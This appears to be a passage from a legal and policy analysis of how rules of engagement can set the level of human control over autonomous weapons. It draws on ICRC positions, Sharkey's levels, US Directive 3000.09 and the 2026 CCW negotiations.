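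| Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Supervisory control | 2: acceptable if the person deliberates on the targets | Semi-autonomous |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unclear; supervisory control is the closest fit | 3: unacceptable | Semi-autonomous |
| Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Supervisory control, meaningful only if there is enough time | 4: unacceptable | Operator-supervised autonomous |
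| Software selects and attacks a target without human involvement | None | 5: unacceptable | Autonomous |

In the first row, Sharkey's level 1, his ideal, requires more than the ICRC's direct control. The operator must fully understand the context of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack, notice changes since the planning stage and have time to weigh the likely harm. There must also be a way to suspend the attack quickly. A drone operator who fires after a two-second glance has direct control in the ICRC's sense but does not meet Sharkey's level 1.

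The sharpest disagreement, in the third row, is over approval. The American directive puts a weapon that needs approval for each target in the same category as one whose operator found the target unaided. Sharkey rejects this kind of approval because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. The guidelines cite an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

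That experiment is a good reason to distrust quick approvals, but it hardly justifies so firm a line between levels 2 and 3. Sharkey acknowledges that automation bias may also make operators accept the top target on a ranked list, yet still considers a list potentially acceptable if they have enough time and attention to deliberate. The same allowance could apply to an operator with twenty minutes to examine a single proposal, while a list of ten targets is little help to someone who must choose in five seconds. A drafter would probably do better to specify the time and evidence available to the operator than the number of targets on the screen.

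The ICRC and Sharkey are closer on vetoes than the table suggests, since both are concerned about whether the operator has enough time. The ICRC allows for supervisory control when there is enough time. At Sharkey's level 4, the operator has only a restricted time to veto an attack, and the guidelines add the legal objection that letting an attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines presumptions in IHL that protect civilians. This objection is much weaker for guns that shoot at incoming missiles, but the guidelines make no exception for them.

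The gap in the last row is a limitation of the ICRC's list. All three modes are forms of control, so none describes a weapon that nobody supervises, such as a mine, or a loitering munition that its crew cannot recall. If a menu of rules contained only these modes, a drafter would have to write a separate rule to forbid unsupervised operation or to permit it in a narrow case.

The American column may soon need revision. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. A multinational force that borrowed the American terms for its own rules would need to copy the definitions into those rules, or the next edition of the directive could change what the rules mean.

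### What the ICRC stresses now

The ICRC's recent papers on autonomous weapons do not use the three modes. The papers include its position paper of October 2025, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026). (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which governments discuss these weapons.) The summary of its 2019 report that the ICRC submitted to the same group of experts had already left out shared control, mentioning only direct and supervisory control.

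The ICRC has not disowned the older report, which the position paper still cites on the opacity of machine learning. A difference in scope probably explains much of the change. The position paper covers only autonomous weapons and leaves out decision-support systems. It also excludes weapons whose critical functions a person directly controls, so it does not discuss the two arrangements that the ICRC ranked highest in 2019.

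For the remaining weapons, the ICRC focuses on people's decisions before activation. Users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty, and the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable for that or that target people. Other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC also wants to limit how long these weapons operate, the area they cover and the number of times they can engage, and would confine them to situations without civilians or civilian objects.

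In 2019 the ICRC treated supervision and the ability to intervene as the minimum needed. It now lists supervision as one requirement among several. Users should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The newer wording leaves room for some weapons that nobody can stop once they are active, provided the other limits are strict enough.

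In the August paper, the ICRC urges governments to keep a requirement for "human judgement and control" in their draft text, along with the practical measures that explain it. Judgement is broader than control because a commander can exercise it before anyone starts supervising, for example by choosing an empty stretch of sea and a one-hour limit. Vestner's proposal already allows for geographical zones and time checks, which a drafter could attach to any of the three modes.

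## What law and national policy settle before the rules are written

Some options are already ruled out when a drafter decides how closely people must control a weapon. Treaties and customary law prohibit some weapons and some attacks, national policy usually prohibits more, and a supplier's contract may add further limits. Governments broadly agree that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons, but disagree about how much it already settles about human control.

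The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to use mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them. It does not ban mines that a soldier sets off by command, so a drafter in one of those states could still issue the Sanremo Handbook's rule 80 F, which covers them. No comparable treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class, so drafters have to work from the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

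### How the ICRC gets from general duties to specific limits

IHL regulates "attacks", but it is unclear when an attack begins if a loitering munition circles for an hour before it strikes, or whether three strikes by one weapon are one attack or three. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC treats each engagement of a target as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. The weapon can then strike without human help, so a person has to make the legal assessment before activation.

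This limits the choice of targets. A target's legal status must be unlikely to change between activation and the strike, because there might be nobody to reassess it in that time. Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, rarely change status. Others, such as a hill, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross or a hotel where they are staying, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The ICRC also points out that sensors can more easily distinguish objects that are military by nature from civilian ones. A military submarine's sonar signature is unlike a merchant ship's, but a utility truck full of soldiers has the same shape as one full of fleeing civilians.

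It is even harder for autonomous weapons to attack people lawfully, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering gains protection at once, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, others only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one picking it up to fire. The ICRC adds that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, which might violate the ban on denying quarter. It concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

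Proportionality limits where and for how long a weapon may operate. It requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and both depend on when and where the strike happens. A mobile radar in an empty field at dawn may be next to a block of flats by noon. The user can count the advantage of several strikes together if they belong to one concerted attack, for instance on the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise each possible strike has to be proportionate on its own. The ICRC infers that users need to cap the area, the duration and the number of strikes, because every extra hour or square kilometre adds outcomes that they have to foresee.

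Users also have to understand the weapon well enough to foresee those outcomes. According to the ICRC, they need to know how its sensors work, what its target profile includes, how it might fail and how it would react to enemy deception. Some weapons may be unpredictable by design, such as those whose software continues to learn after activation or swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways. A weapon can also be predictable in one place and unpredictable in another. ROE can address differences between places, for example by allowing a munition over open sea and forbidding it near a port, but they cannot make an inherently unpredictable weapon lawful.

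The ICRC is too imprecise about machine learning for drafting rules. Its main concern is software that changes during an attack, but its list of weapons likely to be unpredictable includes any that "incorporate machine learning", whether or not the software changes during an attack. Read literally, this would cast doubt on any weapon that recognises targets with a trained model, even if the model stays fixed after testing. The argument about foreseeing effects supports a concern limited to software that changes during an attack much better than it supports this broader one.

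The duty of precautions comes closest to requiring a form of control. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse people from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely controlled drone could do the same job and let its operator call off the strike, the law may require the commander to use the drone. The ICRC adds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions alone. ROE are such instructions, so a commander who follows a lawful rule about supervision must still respond to new information.

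The ICRC bases its proposed treaty bans and limits on these arguments. It says the proposals are grounded in existing law but also add to it, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires. A drafter therefore cannot cite the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons as binding law, but can use the paper's demanding account of what a commander has to know before activating such a weapon.

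### The case that the law requires no particular form of control

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, argued in the journal *International Law Studies* in 2020 that the law of armed conflict regulates results and the care people take. On this view, the law prohibits attacks on civilians and requires reasonable efforts to avoid harming them, but it does not prescribe whether a person or a machine performs a given step. Jensen's title, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict*, also hints that requiring human judgement may mean accepting human error.

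Several governments made related arguments in Geneva in early September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, records Singapore's delegate saying that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not demand perfect prediction. The British delegate cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on targeting, because people applying it must judge "expected" effects and "anticipated" advantage. According to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article about the talks, Israel's delegate similarly argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess harm with the information available before an attack, but that lawful use does not depend on someone being able to foresee the weapon's own effects.

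The law on ordinary weapons gives this reading some support. As Boddens Hosang noted, it does not always require a forward observer for artillery. Gunners can rely on maps, earlier reconnaissance and knowledge of how their shells scatter. If that is enough for artillery, it is hard to see why the law would always require someone to watch a loitering munition. Suppose also that tests showed that a machine mistook civilian vehicles for military ones half as often as trained crews did in the same conditions. A commander who insisted on using the crews would then expect to harm more civilians, which seems contrary to the duty's purpose of sparing them.

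People can also exercise judgement without supervising a system in real time. Israel's delegate told the United Nations meeting that they can do so through the system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Canada holds that control may be direct or indirect, and may come before or during an attack. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where people are unlikely to have time to intervene.

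The ICRC points out that the duty to suspend an attack continues after launch, so care taken beforehand does not discharge it where later intervention is feasible. A commander also has to judge a particular attack, and a low average error rate is not enough for that, because a machine that performed well in tests on open roads may do badly at a crowded crossing. The comparison with artillery is imperfect too, since gunners at least know which place they are shelling.

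The mine ban can support either side. It shows that states have thought human control over the moment of detonation important enough to write into law. But they needed a separate treaty to do it. A 1996 protocol had already set rules on fencing, monitoring and limiting the life of mines, but most states considered it inadequate. The ban would have been much less necessary if the general duties had already outlawed every mine that a person can set off.

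The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. At the September meeting, the ICRC's own delegate told the United Nations group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of the attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Neither reading therefore obliges a drafter to choose one of the ICRC's three modes for every weapon. The two readings differ over which effects a person can responsibly claim to control in advance and how much weight to put on the ability to intervene later.

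### Where the readings lead to different rules

In many cases a drafter could write the same rule under either reading. The table shows the rule each reading would suggest for five uses. The middle column includes the limits that the ICRC wants in a treaty, because a government that accepts its reasoning would probably adopt them as policy without waiting for the treaty.

| Proposed use | ROE based on the ICRC's position | ROE based on the contrary reading |
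|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun against incoming missiles | Permit automatic mode under supervision, away from civilians | Permit automatic mode, with supervision where it helps |
| A loitering munition against military radars in an area without civilians | Permit, with caps on area, time and number of strikes, and with self-destruction if nobody can recall it | Permit, with any caps the commander needs in order to expect lawful effects |
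| A drone against civilian trucks that the enemy is using | Forbid autonomous selection and require a person to choose each truck | Permit if good intelligence indicates that only the enemy is using the road |
| A drone against soldiers in a trench, with no civilians nearby | Forbid autonomous selection | Permit if the commander can reasonably expect the drone to spare the wounded and those surrendering |
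| A weapon whose targeting software continues to learn after activation | Forbid | Permit if tests give enough confidence in its behaviour |

The choice of legal reading hardly affects the first two uses, which resemble what armed forces already do. It matters most for trucks and soldiers. Even under the contrary reading, the rule about soldiers would be hard to satisfy with current sensors, because someone would need evidence that the drone can recognise surrender. The truck shows the disagreement more clearly. Intelligence about a road can be accurate at six in the morning and wrong by eight, and the two readings differ over whether a commander may accept that risk or must have a person look at each vehicle.

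The two readings also differ on who must justify a decision. Suppose a drone has two modes, one that lets the operator cancel a strike and one that does not. A drafter who follows the ICRC would make the first mode the default and ask a commander who doesn't use it to explain why it is not feasible. A drafter who follows the contrary reading would leave the choice to the commander, unless the first mode was expected to reduce harm to civilians. The two rules might usually lead to the same decisions, but the ICRC-based rule would leave a record of why nobody could intervene.

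Before the rules are written, a legal review should have established whether the weapon is lawful. Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to review each new weapon, and the ICRC argues that they must repeat the review if new software changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. If they assumed that a munition would attack only ships in open water, a drafter who wants to allow its use in a harbour should ask them to review that use too.

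### The American standard

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the source of the American categories compared with the ICRC's modes earlier. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This standard applies to weapon design. Commanders, training and ROE determine most of how people exercise that judgement in a given operation.

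The directive leaves the level of human judgement open. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to the same paper, people can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sends an anti-radar munition against a known air-defence site for a two-hour period could meet the American standard even if nobody watches the munition fly. The ICRC would also ask whether supervision was feasible and, if not, whether the munition could destroy or neutralise itself.

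The 2023 edition also sets more specific requirements. Weapons must pass realistic tests and complete engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Certain supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from review if they select only materiel targets, meaning objects and not people.

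The directive therefore makes an American weapon that selects human targets by itself harder to get approved, but does not ban it. The lack of a ban is the clearest contrast with the ICRC's proposals. It also means that an American drafter who wants to keep a person in charge of every attack on people has to write that into the ROE or another order.

In June 2026 the president ordered an update that was due by September, so a drafter should check which edition is in force. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is in any case too loose to serve as a rule of engagement, because an operator can't tell from it whether to wait for approval.

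Russia, which is exchanging AI-assisted drone attacks with Ukraine, leaves even more to each government. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control is important for complying with IHL but that states should decide its forms and methods. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Because states keep most ROE secret, outsiders could hardly check what form of control a government with this policy had chosen.

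### What the Geneva experts agreed in September

In the CCW talks, states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report with "elements" for a future instrument. The text is not binding and leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty, but it is still the best guide to what governments with opposed views can accept.

The adopted report's definition, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from that December, required a "functionally integrated combination", but the adopted report requires only that the parts operate together. Sari warns that this could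 cover a loose network of sensors and software whose components change from one attack to the next, so that nobody could say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon.

The definition uses the word "capable", and shortly before the report's adoption, the chair told the United Nations meeting that the test is what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous attack mode would therefore seem to fall under the definition even if the ROE allowed only remote control. That rule would affect how well the force complied with any limits on such weapons, but the limits would still apply to the drone.

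The chair also explained that the people planning or carrying out an attack have selected a specific group of targets if they have picked a particular formation. If they have only named a class, and the system determines which members to attack, the system is still autonomous. For example, "the six tanks now at the bridge" is a specific group, while "any tank in the valley" is a class. This explanation would also help a drafter apply the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, which likewise depends on whether an operator has selected the "group".

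Delegates at the United Nations meeting disagreed over word order in the text on human control. Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", and the final week's draft changed this to "control and human judgement". Israel said the old phrase could easily be read to mean ongoing human control over the system's operation. Britain welcomed the change because human mechanisms are only part of the wider controls that a force applies to its people and equipment. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one on the understanding that humans exercise the control.

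The adopted report used the new word order. Presenting it a week later, the chair told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and includes measures for exercising them. Because "human" does not come before "control", a government could count software limits as control, such as a map boundary that a drone cannot cross. That is defensible if a person set the boundary for the mission and understood what it would prevent, but much less so if the boundary came with the drone and nobody checked it.

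Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures, such as limits on targets, area and time, were compulsory. The ICRC told the United Nations meeting that every autonomous weapon needed all of these measures, though the details would vary and the draft set no maximum area or duration. Canada considered them dependent on context, not cumulative obligations. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". That wording might have ruled out munitions that operators cannot recall after launch, and Singapore considered it impossible to apply to air defence.

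Türkiye joined the consensus after stating for the United Nations record that, in its view, the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkish drafters could therefore accept the Geneva text and still write very permissive ROE, while Austrian drafters could cite the same text to support strict supervision.

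The adopted report is weaker than the preceding draft. A comparison in 한겨레21 found that it no longer contained a requirement for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a ban on using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires, or a cap on the number of autonomous engagements. The United States had opposed the ban, arguing that it duplicated a provision requiring any use to comply with international law. If that is right, the deletion did not change commanders' duties. But Austria replied that the passage fully reflected existing duties and that nobody had objected to it for a long time, which makes its last-minute removal harder to dismiss as an editorial change.

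In August the ICRC complained that two of its priorities were already missing from the draft. The draft had no ban on weapons that target people, and negotiators had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still wanted states to treat the draft as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly called the adopted report an incomplete reflection of the progress made but sufficient for starting negotiations.

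### What governments decided in November, and what they left open

The next step was the CCW's review conference in November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Pressure for a treaty was considerable. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

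The conference reached a more modest result. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the same outcome as a failure to agree on rules, because Russia had blocked formal treaty negotiations and the 128 countries involved would continue talking until 2028. Both accounts are fair, since governments now have a mandate to draft rules but none has promised to be bound by them.

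Most of the questions that matter to a drafter remain open. The experts have not decided whether the text will forbid autonomous attacks on people, restrict attacks to objects that are military by nature, or make the measures of control compulsory. They also have not decided what "control" covers when no human is operating the system. Even a binding protocol adopted in 2028 would take time to enter into force and would apply only to states that joined it.

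Until then, each government will write its ROE under existing law as its lawyers interpret it. A state that agrees with the ICRC can adopt the ICRC's proposed limits now, since ROE may always be stricter than the law. In a coalition, that state would have to tell its partners which autonomous attacks its forces will not carry out, and perhaps which ones they will not support with targeting data.

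## How the required control varies with task, target, place and phase

After law and policy have ruled out some uses, drafters must still decide how closely people should control the rest. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, more complex tasks or surroundings require more direct human control, especially where a failure could kill people or damage property. For example, an aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because far fewer unexpected things happen in the sky than on a street. By the same reasoning, a weapon that looks for warships on the open sea needs less direct control than one that looks for armoured vehicles in a suburb.

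The principle ranks situations but sets no threshold. To apply it, a drafter has to work out what makes a situation complex for a particular weapon.

### Reliable weapons with unpredictable results

A drafter can infer little about a weapon's predictability (what it will do in a given place at a given time) from its reliability (how often it fails). An anti-personnel mine may detonate every time something heavy enough presses on it, and everyone may understand why, but nobody knows whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it, or whether that will happen next week or years after the war. An anti-radar loitering munition is unpredictable in the same way, but for hours instead of years.

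Unreliability and unpredictability also have different remedies. Better engineering and maintenance make a weapon more reliable, but a drafter of rules of engagement (ROE) can do little about reliability except refuse to authorise a weapon that fails too often. Predictability also depends on where and when the weapon is used, which ROE can limit.

Test results cover only the conditions tested. The ICRC asks what it means for a self-driving car's software to identify something as "94% pedestrian" when nobody can test every scene the car might encounter. In war, the enemy also tries to fool the software. Researchers have made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign by putting small stickers on the sign, and an army hiding its tanks has a much stronger reason to try such tricks. Before relaxing control over a weapon, a drafter should therefore check where the weapon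 performed well, and treat a very different place as untested.

### What makes a situation need closer control

A drafter can start with the function the system performs. Recognising an incoming missile is fairly simple. The ICRC describes air-defence software that fires if an object's speed and path fall within set limits. Deciding whether a man beside a truck is fighting, fleeing or mending the engine is far harder. Navigation, detection and tracking can therefore often run under supervision in places where identification and attack need direct control.

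The type of target matters almost as much. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) expect weapons used against people to need close supervision or direct control in all circumstances, because a person's legal status can change from moment to moment. Against objects, they think a force could do without supervision in some narrow circumstances, if other limits give enough certainty that civilians are safe. The precision of the target profile also matters, because a profile as broad as "vehicles" includes ambulances, while the radar signature of one type of missile launcher matches very little else.

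A weapon may endanger civilians even if it never mistakes them for a target. A good sensor can tell a fishing boat from a frigate, but an attack on the frigate may still sink a fishing boat nearby. A drafter therefore needs to know how many munitions a weapon carries and how powerful they are, as well as how well it recognises targets.

A gun fixed to a ship or a base threatens only what comes within range, and its crew usually know the surroundings. A mobile weapon may reach places that nobody has surveyed. To limit this risk, a person can steer the weapon by remote control while software selects and attacks the targets. The weapon then goes only where the operator steers it, but it is still autonomous by the ICRC's definition.

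Direct control also needs a communications link that carries sensor data to the operator and commands back. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a command and its execution can range from milliseconds to minutes. A veto fails if the operator has five seconds to object and the message takes ten to arrive. An enemy may also jam the link, so a rule that relies on supervision needs other limits that work without the link, such as a narrow list of targets and a fail-safe. A ground robot's fail-safe can usually be to stop where it is, but an aircraft can't do that, so an order to "deactivate" might mean flying home or crashing into a chosen field.

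### How far limits on area and time can replace supervision

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of things a weapon can encounter. Suppose civilian vehicles resembling the target appear at random, at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours will then encounter *r* × *A* × *T* of them on average.

In a desert district where *r* is 0.01, a weapon that searches a box two kilometres on each side for ten minutes would meet an average of about 0.007 such vehicles, or one in every 150 missions. If it searched a box twenty kilometres on each side for nine hours, it would meet an average of 36. Tight limits on area and time could therefore replace much of the supervision in the desert. But in a town where *r* is 10, the weapon would meet about seven lookalikes in ten minutes even in the small box. No practical limit on area or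 time would make up for that, so a person would have to check each target.

The calculation is crude and assumes that civilians and enemies do not react to the weapon. An enemy who learns that the weapon does not attack in towns may park launchers in one. Tight limits also fail when the target's status can change, since a soldier in a ten-metre trench can surrender within seconds. They also fail if the explosion reaches beyond the box.

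Closer supervision can make a larger area acceptable, because the operator can reject objects that only resemble the target. Supervision is less useful for long missions. Boulanin and colleagues point out that attention declines over time, so a weapon that runs for many hours needs a narrower target profile, tighter boundaries and fail-safes even if somebody is watching it.

### Controls on the weapon, the surroundings and the human role

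Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three kinds:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters limit its targets, area, running time and effects, and include fail-safes.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon or keep the weapon away from civilians. A navy can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships, and an army can put up barriers and warning signs.
- Controls through human-machine interaction let people supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

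Direct, shared and supervisory control are all forms of human-machine interaction, so a drafter who considers only those modes overlooks most of the options. Participants at a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm applied control measures to fictional but realistic uses of weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the surroundings, the target profile, the sensors, the communications and how long a weapon could loiter. No single combination of measures seemed to suit every case. The right one depended on the weapon, where it was used and who used it, including how well they understood the system.

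When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger. A ship's crew cannot assess twenty incoming missiles one by one, but it can restrict its defensive guns to fast objects on a collision course and use automatic mode only when the surrounding sea and air are clear. A patrol in a market town can seldom keep civilians out, so it needs narrowly defined targets and a person closely controlling each weapon.

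This substitution has limits. Users must still judge whether an attack is lawful, however well they have fenced off the area. Boulanin and colleagues also insist that human involvement at earlier stages, such as design, cannot replace control measures at the point of use. They are less consistent about supervision, writing that any scenario will probably need all three kinds of measure but accepting that some weapons used against objects might not need a supervisor.

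### Rules with conditions and a strict default

Drafters still have to turn these variables into rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose doing so with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission (defensive or offensive, against people or objects, planned or improvised), the place (above all whether civilians are present) and how the weapon works (whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm). The "then" part states the human control required.

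Amoroso and Tamburrini developed the scheme because they considered uniform standards either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this can work for deliberate targeting, which covers objectives that planners already know about and can map. It is of little use for dynamic targeting, which pursues targets that turn up during the operation. A ban on all autonomy, by contrast, would outlaw the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells, rockets or missiles and have caused little legal controversy.

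For the "then" part, they adapted Sharkey's five levels. By default, a person finds and selects the target unaided or chooses it from a list that software provides. States could allow less control only through internationally agreed exceptions. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) refined the exceptions, which the table summarises.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
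| No exception applies | A person selects the target, unaided or from a list |
| Planners have already chosen the target | A person may approve the attack after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
| The targets are people or crewed vehicles, in a place such as a desert or the high seas with no civilians present | A person may approve each attack after checking for anyone wounded or surrendering |
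| The weapon only defends, and only against objects, in a sufficiently structured setting | A person may supervise, with the power to veto |
| The weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm | This counts in favour of the default |

They rule out attacks with no human involvement after activation, unless the limits on space and time are tight enough that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

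Sharkey considered approval and vetoes unacceptable, so the scheme is more permissive than the scale it is based on. The 2021 article is a little stricter than the 2019 version, in which supervision with a veto could be enough for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. It limits that exception to defence against objects, which matters for air defence because the targets may be crewed bombers as well as missiles.

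The British Brimstone missile shows where the default applies. An aircraft can fire several missiles at a line of tanks that a person has picked, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as human selection. Brimstone could also search for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator had drawn. The operator had to believe that the box contained valid targets, but the missile selected which to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this second use a borderline case and would not exempt it from the default.

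An early version of the Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the ROE for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification, and the manufacturer added laser guidance so that a person could choose the target. This case is unusually direct evidence that ROE can determine the form of human control and even a weapon's design. But Amoroso and Tamburrini do not quote the rule, so it is unclear whether the rule mentioned autonomy or only required a kind of identification that the missile could not provide.

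### When conditions change faster than the rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise the objection that a battlefield may not stay in one category for long. The Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition, can search for radars for up to nine hours, so the condition "no civilians present" may be true at launch but no longer true when it strikes.

The strict default helps in part, because control reverts to a person choosing the target if the conditions for an exception no longer hold or nobody knows whether they do. A drafter can also make exceptions expire unless a commander renews them, so that forgetting to update a classification leads to more control, not less. Vestner's essay for the Lieber Institute describes a cascading letter of authority that defines who may change which parameters. Such a letter could let almost anyone tighten control at once but only a named superior relax it. The Asser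 Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025) reports that participants in an expert workshop saw a need for flexible guidelines that fit the context.

A new classification has no effect on a munition that can't be recalled or receive the update. For such a munition, the drafter has to ask before launch whether the conditions will last for the whole flight, and shorten or forbid the flight if that is doubtful. The objection is right in this case, but where an operator can still intervene, it is mainly a reason to write conditions that the operator can observe. For example, "no vehicles other than tanks on the camera" is easier to check in a hurry than "structured environment".

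Requiring international agreement is a greater obstacle, since governments would take years to negotiate the exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini had a treaty in mind, but a state could use the same structure in its own ROE and let the authority that issues the ROE approve the exceptions. Some protection would be lost, because a government could write itself generous exceptions and keep them secret.

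### Deterrence, hostilities and stabilisation

Vestner's working paper *From Strategy to Orders* (2023) repeats the suggestion that ROE could set the level of autonomy for phases of an operation, but does not specify what each phase would need. The variables above suggest some answers.

During deterrence, opposing forces face each other without fighting, and the worst mistake would be to start a war. The main justification for force is self-defence, which often requires judging the other side's intentions. Software can detect another ship's targeting radar much more easily than it can tell an imminent attack from harassment. A drafter of the rules would therefore want a person to decide on any use of force, except against missiles already in flight towards the ship. Surveillance and navigation could remain largely autonomous, though an autonomous drone that strays across a border might also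 provoke a crisis.

Hostilities bring more targets, faster attacks and more jamming, which make direct control harder. The enemy's tanks and radars are now lawful targets, and a drafter could permit autonomous attacks on them in areas without civilians. But hostilities also include fighting in cities, and few environments are more complex, so the phase alone cannot justify looser control there.

During stabilisation, civilians return, fighters may wear no uniform, and much of the troops' work resembles policing, so a person should again choose the targets. A base may still need an automatic gun to defend it against rockets, although the debris may now fall on houses that people have moved back into.

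A phase is most useful as a starting point, which the drafter then adjusts for place and target. Phases can overlap, since people may be rebuilding in one valley while others are still fighting in the next. The rule should name the person who declares when and where each phase begins. The rule also has to cover weapons that are already active. If a ceasefire starts at midnight, a munition launched at 11 p.m. with nine hours of endurance will still be searching for targets. The rule could require the crew to recall it, or forbid launching munitions that would outlast the phase.

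### From planning an attack to assessing it

Control can also vary within a single attack, which may take only minutes. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that the level of automation can in principle change over time for any function of a system. Drafters have to decide which of these changes the rules of engagement should allow.

American and NATO forces often divide an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing where the target is and what it is, and "target" means choosing a weapon and deciding whether to attack. A drafter might let a drone find and track vehicles under supervision, require a person to identify them and decide whether to attack, and then let the missile guide itself. In a deliberate attack, planners have done most of this work beforehand, and the operator mainly checks that the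 planners' information is still correct.

Boulanin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a weapon's journey. The weapon may need less supervision while travelling to the target area than after it has arrived, armed, and started to search. A crew could supervise several weapons in transit and concentrate on one at a time once they arrived. That works only if the enemy cannot cut the link when close control becomes necessary. If the rule requires supervision during the search, the weapon should therefore not begin searching without a working link.

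Assessment after a strike can select the next target if software concludes that a tank has survived and the weapon is allowed to attack again. By then, the crew may have climbed out to surrender, or rescuers may have arrived. A rule that requires a person to approve the first strike should state whether the approval also covers a second.

### Air and missile defence as existing practice

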